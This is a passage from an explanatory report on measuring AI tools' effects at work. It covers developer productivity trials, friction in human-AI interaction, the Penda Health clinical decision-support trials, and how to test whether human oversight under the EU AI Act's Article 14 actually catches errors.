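The gap of 40 percentage points can't be assumed to apply to every survey. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had measured both believed and actual productivity gains in the same people. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so better tools could explain part of the difference. The trial also covered large, mature projects that the developers knew very well, which left less room for AI to help.

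### When people refuse the control condition

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the experiment had a more serious problem than the width of its intervals.

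By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

This can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from ten hours to eight. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

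*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The 12% estimate still covers only tasks that developers were willing to submit.

Other problems probably biased the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly abandon the tasks that are slow without AI, the remaining tasks make working without it look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

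METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and a poor guide to the real effect. Based on conversations with participants, it thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown it had measured earlier therefore does not represent its view of AI's current effect on programmers.

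METR has suggested several ways to repair the design, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from choosing convenient ones, but the work would be less realistic. Randomly assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with AI or without it would also lead them to withhold fewer tasks, but more people might refuse to join and the results would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply, but would cost more.

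### From faster tasks to faster organisations

The newest evidence mostly concerns whole projects and companies. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that write code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. All three figures could be correct, but a company that reported only lines of code would greatly exaggerate its progress.

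At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is still as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Developers in METR's first trial wrote more code without getting faster, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

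For its most recent judgement on speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI.

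Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

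The figures 12 and 1.9 describe different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how wrong the staff were. Suppose AI makes the steps that take up half of a project's time 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then takes $0.5 + 0.5/12 \approx 0.54$ of its former time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Someone who works mainly on the faster steps could truthfully report a twelvefold gain.

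The assessment's benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's findings are good evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's development, but a trial is still needed to measure how much faster a typical programmer completes a typical task.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method to use | Main weakness |
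|---|---|---|
| How many people use the tool, and how often? | Usage logs | They don't show whether the tool helped |
| Do people like it, and why do some avoid it? | Interviews, supported by a survey | People may be polite, and those who gave up are hard to reach |
| What do people use it for, and do they keep the output? | Diaries completed on the day, checked against logs | Keen users are more likely to complete them |
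| Where does the time go? | Observation or screen recordings | Small samples, and people who know someone is watching |
| Is the finished work better? | Blind scoring of work done with and without the tool | Test tasks may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Does the tool make a given task faster? | A timed trial that assigns tasks at random | People may refuse to work without the tool |
| Does the organisation get more done? | Random or staggered introduction by team, measured by finished work | Slow, and teams affect one another |
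| Do reviewers catch the tool's mistakes? | A planted-error test | Reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test |

When methods disagree, evaluators should first check that the methods measured the same thing, in similar people and with the same version of the tool. If they did, evaluators should usually give more weight to the method that required less guessing. But if the people or tasks that method left out could explain the difference, evaluators should collect the missing evidence and report both results separately, because neither method would support an average of the two.

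By this rule, the measured times in METR's first trial are better evidence than the developers' impressions, because both came from the same people doing the same tasks. In the second trial, the measured gain could easily have been so small because of the tasks that developers withheld, so the trial can't refute reports of large gains. For data analysis at the Department for Business and Trade, the observed sessions required less guessing than the diaries but included only six people. The department therefore shouldn't count on saving 0.6 hours per analysis, or conclude that Copilot slows its analysts down. It could ask a few dozen analysts to do several real analyses each, flip a coin before each one to decide whether they may use Copilot, and have someone who doesn't know how the coin landed check the answers.

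## How are friction points found, and how does one know that a fix worked?

A timed trial can show that a tool slows people down, but to improve the tool, an organisation also has to know which step causes the delay. Most friction arises at one of six points.

| Where it arises | What the user does | Possible sign in a usage log | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the request | Rewrites the prompt | Several similar prompts in a row | The user is exploring options |
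| Waiting | Sits idle or starts something else | A long gap before the answer | The user had other work to do anyway |
| Checking | Reads, tests or looks things up | A long pause after the answer | The user has gone to lunch |
| Repairing | Corrects the output or redoes it | Edits, reversals, complaints | The user has changed their mind |
| Switching tools | Copies material between programs | Repeated pasting | The task needs several sources |
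| Answering permission requests | Approves or refuses each action | Approvals within a second or two | The actions are routine |

The log alone rarely shows which explanation is right. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked the users for the explanations. They studied GitHub Copilot (a different product from the two Copilots described earlier), which in 2022 mainly suggested how to continue the code a programmer was typing. Each of 21 programmers worked on a set task for up to about 20 minutes, then immediately watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch between two logged events with one of 12 activities.

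Checking suggestions took the most time, 22.4% of the average session, compared with 14.1% for writing new code and 4.2% for waiting. Activities specific to Copilot took 51.5% in total. The net time Copilot added is unknown, because nobody did the tasks without it, and programmers would have needed some of that 51.5% to write the code themselves. Eleven of the 21 programmers had also never used Copilot before.

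The labels showed that programmers often accepted a suggestion first and read it afterwards, sometimes because accepted code appears in colour and is easier to read. The average checking time for these suggestions was 3.3 seconds up to acceptance, but 15.2 seconds with later checks included. Programmers later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked first. An acceptance rate counts both groups as successes, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code survives after, say, ten minutes.

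Coding agents have changed how users divide their time. Agents can work for minutes or hours, so users wait and check the work in longer stretches. Agents also ask for permissions that GitHub Copilot didn't need in 2022.

### What a failure costs

A simple model shows how these steps add up. If $p$ is the time spent prompting, $w$ waiting and $c$ checking, $f$ the chance that the output fails and $r$ the time needed to repair it, the average time with AI is

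$$T = p + w + c + f r$$

Suppose a task takes 12 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 2 minutes to prompt, 1 to wait and 4 to check, and 30% of outputs need another 15 minutes of repair. The average is $2 + 1 + 4 + 0.3 \times 15 = 11.5$ minutes, so the tool saves half a minute per task. If a fraction $f$ of outputs need repair, the saving disappears when $7 + 15f = 12$, or $f = 1/3$.

The 11.5-minute figure is an average: seven in ten tasks take 7 minutes and the other three take 22, so a user who thinks of a typical task will believe the tool saves five minutes. The model also helps to choose what to fix. Removing the wait would save one minute per task, while cutting the failure chance from 30% to 20% would save a minute and a half on average.

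The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose instead that the four-minute check catches 80% of failures, a one-minute skim catches 40%, and each missed failure takes up an hour of somebody else's time later. The user spends an average of 10.6 minutes with the careful check and 5.8 with the skim, so skimming looks more efficient. When the other person's time is included, the average rises to 14.2 minutes with the careful check and 16.6 with the skim. An evaluator who timed only the user would wrongly recommend skimming, and would also miss that doing the task by hand takes less time overall than either.

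Making checks easier is therefore often a better fix than encouraging people to skip them. One way is to have the AI explain its answer, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced *overreliance* (following the AI when it is wrong) only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

### Looking for friction in conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used Clio to look for friction in 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website from April and May 2026. They counted anything that slowed a user's progress as friction and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Of these cases, 19.4% began with the user, usually because the request was vague or incomplete. The model caused another 38.6%, for example by making something up. In the remaining 42.0%, the user left something out and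 the model then misread the request. If this breakdown is right, having the tool ask for missing details might remove more friction than a more capable model would.

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. When they challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of conversations ended productively, according to the classifier. Rewording a request worked less well, and when users did so after removing an image, 40.4% of conversations ended unproductively. These figures don't prove that challenging the model works better, since people may do it mostly when they know the subject well enough to solve the problem anyway.

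The labels need more testing. For each question they put to the classifier, Shao and colleagues compared its labels with their own on ten conversations from the public WildChat collection. The classifier agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it agreed on all ten. This shows only that the instructions fit those ten conversations. Even ten correct labels on new conversations would have been compatible with an error rate of about 26%. The data also can't show when someone gave up and left the website. The 49.7% is best read as a sign that friction is common, and the categories as suggestions for where to look.

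Frustration is hard to detect. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), seven of eight voice models detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a speaker's tone unless the words also expressed it. The speech was synthetic English, so results might differ with real voices. A company that relied on such a model to find unhappy callers would probably miss those who sounded mildly frustrated but spoke politely.

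Conversation length is an ambiguous sign of friction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that satisfaction falls as coding conversations get longer and that 71.4% of 14-turn conversations involved fixing bugs. But Shao and colleagues found that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones (12.4 turns against 6.5), perhaps only because people took more care.

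Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, found that dissatisfied users may send either more or fewer messages, so message counts can mislead. They studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose users can rate its work from one to five stars. In 20 sessions with low ratings, users sent more and more messages, with growing annoyance, as the same errors recurred. With a different underlying model, users gave lower ratings and sent 32% fewer messages, apparently because they gave up sooner. The best statistical model for predicting ratings from the logs had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual ratings, and language models given the whole session did worse. Such predictions can help choose which sessions a person should read, but they are unreliable for any one session.

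### Friction worth keeping

Some friction, such as copying the same number between two programs, only wastes effort. Other friction makes people think, and designers sometimes add it on purpose through *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick decision so that the person considers it more carefully.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some participants had to give an answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change it. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

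Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose between designs by user satisfaction would tend to pick the one that let through the most errors.

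The trade-off may depend on what the interruption asks of people. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load, but users thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. Asking both kinds gave no clear advantage and may have done harm. In an experiment with 373 participants cited in *AI Watchdog*, three cognitive forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

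The cost model can roughly test whether an interruption is worthwhile. In the example with missed failures, a one-minute question saves as much time as it takes if it raises the catch rate by about 7.4 percentage points, because each failure caught early saves 45 minutes. If failures were rarer, or catching them early saved less time, the same question would take more time than it saved.

Effort spent on checking isn't always useful, either. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to review an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the system's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded preferences, so an evaluator would still have to test whether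 selective checking catches more wrong grades.

### Three ways to test a change

An *A/B test* randomly assigns each user or conversation to one of two versions of a system during the same period, so other events affect both equally. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues ran several on OpenHands, a coding agent that had about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions during the study. Showing users the agent's plan raised their ratings by about 3%, and changing the underlying model shifted ratings by 6–8%. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks. Both models are from 2025, but the result is still a good reason to test changes with real users.

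Only about 5% of interactions received a rating, so the researchers also used predicted ratings for the rest. For each version, they estimated average satisfaction as

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and $\lambda$ is smaller when the predictions are less informative. If real ratings average 4.1, the predictions average 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones, and $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is 3.9. This method made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. But it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and Chen, Malhotra and colleagues found that people who gave ratings sent more messages. If users who don't give ratings are unhappy for reasons that the logs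 don't record, the narrower interval will still be centered too high.

A/B tests can mislead in other ways. OpenHands assigned versions by conversation, so a returning user could get a plan one day and none the next. The test therefore couldn't show how habits would develop with either version. Teams that check many measures may also find apparent improvements by chance. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%.

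In a *staggered roll-out*, every team eventually gets the change, but teams start on different dates, ideally in random order. Evaluators compare teams that have the change with teams that are still waiting. This design suits changes that colleagues have to adopt together, and staff may accept a delay more readily than never getting the change. The comparison is misleading if the most enthusiastic teams go first, if waiting teams copy the others, or if the developer updates the tool partway through. Early teams have also had more practice by the end, which can look like a growing benefit.

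Researchers sometimes have to use differences in adoption that they didn't control. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite such a natural experiment by Sarkar, in which organisations that used the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, merged 26% more code changes than organisations that didn't. How much of the difference the agent caused depends on whether the two groups would otherwise have merged changes at similar rates.

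A *before-and-after comparison* takes the fewest resources of any design and is the easiest to misread. Teams often fix a problem after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. Other things also change at the same time. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, introduced automatic reminders about treatment guidelines in 2019–2020 and reports that adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the 40% was a national figure, and Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so the reminders' effect is unknown. Penda evaluated its next tool much more rigorously.

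### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers a tool that used a language model to comment on their notes. The officers had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

In the second version, AI Consult, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red warning stays on screen until the clinician acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the friction that Penda found during testing. An early design gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or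 pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and felt awkward about changing them. Closing one red warning could trigger another check of half-finished notes, and so another warning. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in *shadow mode*, which recorded the warnings without showing them. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The groups included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

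Penda's main log measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the notes was still a red warning. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were doing little more about them than clinicians who couldn't. The log didn't record whether they had missed the warnings, ignored them or had good reasons to disagree. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and found most of them sound.

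Staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic during the first month and found a problem that testing had missed, which was that the tool's advice arrived too late when so many people used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help, and showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the other group.

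The comparison group makes it unlikely that easier cases or a change of season caused the fall. It can't separate the effects of faster software and coaching, because the same clinicians got both. Ranking clinicians by the measure also gave them a reason to meet the software's criteria, perhaps by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient differently.

Penda therefore needed an independent judgement of quality. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

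| Type of error | Without AI Consult, from March | With AI Consult, from March | Relative reduction from March (95% interval) | Relative reduction in the first month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) |
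| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) |

These results are good evidence that AI Consult reduced errors in the notes. Korom and colleagues also argue that it worked better once active coaching began, but this is less certain. The reduction in treatment errors grew by about 8 percentage points, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 9 points. The reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller.

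The doctors judged the visits only from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in what they did. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Ratings by GPT-4.1 showed a much larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had learned to write for a similar model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to prefer the doctors' ratings.

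Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the mean rose by about as much as the median, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error averted, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. Clinicians didn't seem to resent the extra time. All 36 who answered the survey said the tool improved the care they gave, and its Net Promoter Score was 78, but more than a third of those with access didn't reply.

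Follow-up calls eight days later showed no clear benefit to patients. Among patients who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they expected.

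A second trial, which began four days after the first study ended, focused on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

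The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because patients with and without the tool were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. If failures are more common at such a clinic, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

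Experts again rated the notes and treatment plans as better with AI Consult, and this time the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, and clinicians didn't follow 23% of the red warnings that experts reviewed. Agweyu and colleagues note that clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could pick up ideas from each other, which would make any benefit look smaller. Some clinicians in the comparison group may already have used AI Consult during the earlier study.

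Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures, roughly 14 times as many as this one enrolled. Few organisations could run a trial that large, so most will have to judge a fix by the errors that independent experts find, without knowing how much it helps the people they serve.

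## What must be measured to say that human oversight works?

In Penda's clinics, software checked people's work, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require that people check *high-risk* AI systems and can stop them. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. To show that its overseers reduce harm, an organisation needs to know how many errors they stop, how many sound outputs they make worse, and what would have happened without them.

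### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to:

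- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there.

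Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and it requires only that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should instead regulate the risk of bias itself. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops had less than 15 seconds per answer, a time limit that awareness of automation bias would not have changed.

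Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, but an amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

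The new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the standards are unfinished. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, companies can't avoid the high-risk category just by putting a person in the process.

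The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard translates the law into technical specifications, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the recognised European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up their AI work. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts, monitoring continuously, and situations in which nobody can intervene in real time. It also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, but that clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure.

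The international bodies ISO and IEC have a separate draft, ISO/IEC 42105. It was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Its title describes it as guidance.

### Checklists or tests?

Until the standards are final, auditors have to decide for themselves what counts as proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

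Checklists are quick, and auditors already use them for other products. Companies can also use them to see whether they meet the requirements. This matters most to small firms without a compliance department, which uncertainty might deter from using AI at all. But a company can meet every item on the list and still have overseers who catch almost nothing. Auditors could also always add another item, such as one about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

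Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they are expensive and need skilled evaluators. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. An evaluator also needs roughly 92 errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 4,600 outputs to encounter that many errors naturally, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for each output. Deliberately planting errors makes the test much shorter.

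Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but it would miss the most worrying cases, where oversight that doesn't work clearly passes the checklist. It would be better to decide whether to run a test based on how much harm a missed error could cause.

Checklists are more useful for showing that oversight fails than for showing that it works. An overseer who has no authority to override the system can't provide effective oversight, and no experiment is needed to establish that. But confirming that the overseer has this authority doesn't tell an auditor whether they use it, or use it on the right cases. It therefore makes sense to start with a checklist, fix whatever fails, and then test.

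In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems to test users' judgement and possible overconfidence. Deployers could then run planted-error tests without the cost of building their own software. They would need a reliable way to intercept any planted error that a reviewer approved, so that it didn't affect a real patient or applicant.

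### Three levels of success

A test also needs a definition of success. Gaube and colleagues' three levels of effectiveness require different evidence.

| Level | What the overseer does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence | How often the system hands over when it should, whether the person understands the situation, and how the case ends |
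| Error detection | Identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them | Catch rate, false alarm rate, and whether interventions work |
| Synergy | Corrects bad outputs and trusts good ones | Results of the person alone, the system alone and both together, on comparable cases |

Success at one level of oversight is poor evidence of success at another. Staff who cope well when a benefits system crashes may still approve a plausible but wrong calculation. Someone who catches most wrong calculations may also change so many right ones that the office would make fewer mistakes without their review. A claim that oversight works should therefore specify the level. Handover depends heavily on how quickly people can respond, which must be tested separately.

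### Four points at which oversight can fail

For an overseer to stop an error, the case has to reach them, they have to notice that something is wrong, they have to decide to act, and the action has to work. If $R$, $N$, $D$ and $W$ stand for these four events, the chance of stopping an error is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(R)\times P(N\mid R)\times P(D\mid R,N)\times P(W\mid R,N,D)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(N\mid R)$ is the chance that the overseer notices an error that has reached them. Suppose a system produces 200 wrong outputs.

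| Step | Errors that get this far | Conditional probability | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case reaches the overseer | 180 of 200 | 90% | Check a random sample of the cases nobody reviewed |
| The overseer notices the error | 150 of 180 | 83% | Plant errors and ask reviewers to mark anything suspicious |
| The overseer decides to act | 135 of 150 | 90% | Compare what reviewers marked with what they overrode |
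| The action works | 120 of 135 | 89% | Follow each override to the final outcome |

Every step succeeds more than four-fifths of the time, but the overseer stops only 60% of the errors. If the overseer noticed every error, this would rise only to 72%, because some would still get through at the other three steps. Training people to watch for automation bias mainly helps with noticing, so it can't solve the whole problem.

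Failures have occurred at each step. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses such failures to challenge common assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that a system will pass difficult cases to a person. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which British patients used to get medical advice, sometimes missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. If software wrongly reassures a patient instead of referring them, no doctor gets a chance to correct the mistake.

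Experts can also miss errors in the cases they see. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to catch these errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

Other overseers suspect a mistake but don't act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices issued rather than the accuracy of those notices. Allegheny County staff sometimes accepted risk scores against their own judgement.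 An approval rate doesn't distinguish overseers who kept quiet about a suspected mistake from those who saw nothing wrong.

Finally, an objection may have no effect. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

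The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit their role. An auditor can check much of this with a checklist. It is harder to establish whether overseers have those intentions, though targets like Robodebt's are a strong warning sign that they may not.

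Evaluators also shouldn't multiply the four probabilities if they come from separate studies. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle. All the obvious errors reach the overseer, who notices 90% of them. Only 60% of the subtle ones do, and the overseer notices 40% of those. The overseer therefore notices 57% of all errors. An evaluator would get 52% by multiplying the share of all errors that reach the overseer (80%) by the noticing rate in a test with equal numbers of both kinds (65%). If the system mostly sent people the subtle cases, the estimate would be too high instead. It is safer to follow the same errors through all four steps.

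The first step is especially hard to measure because few errors escape review. In the example, 20 errors never reach the overseer. If they are spread among 6,000 unreviewed outputs, a random sample of 300 has about a 37% chance of containing none. An auditor who found no errors in such a sample couldn't conclude that every error had reached the overseer.

### Separating skill from willingness to object

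The catch rate is also misleading on its own. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but make the system useless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well someone can tell wrong outputs from sound ones and how readily they object.

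In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever an output looks more suspicious than some threshold. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The first measure, $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups, and zero means the reviewer can't tell them apart. The second, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

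Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1% sees 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The reviewer catches 120 errors, misses 80 and overturns 98 of the 9,800 sound outputs. Since $z(0.60) \approx 0.25$ and $z(0.01) \approx -2.33$, $d'$ is about 2.58 and $c$ is about 1.04.

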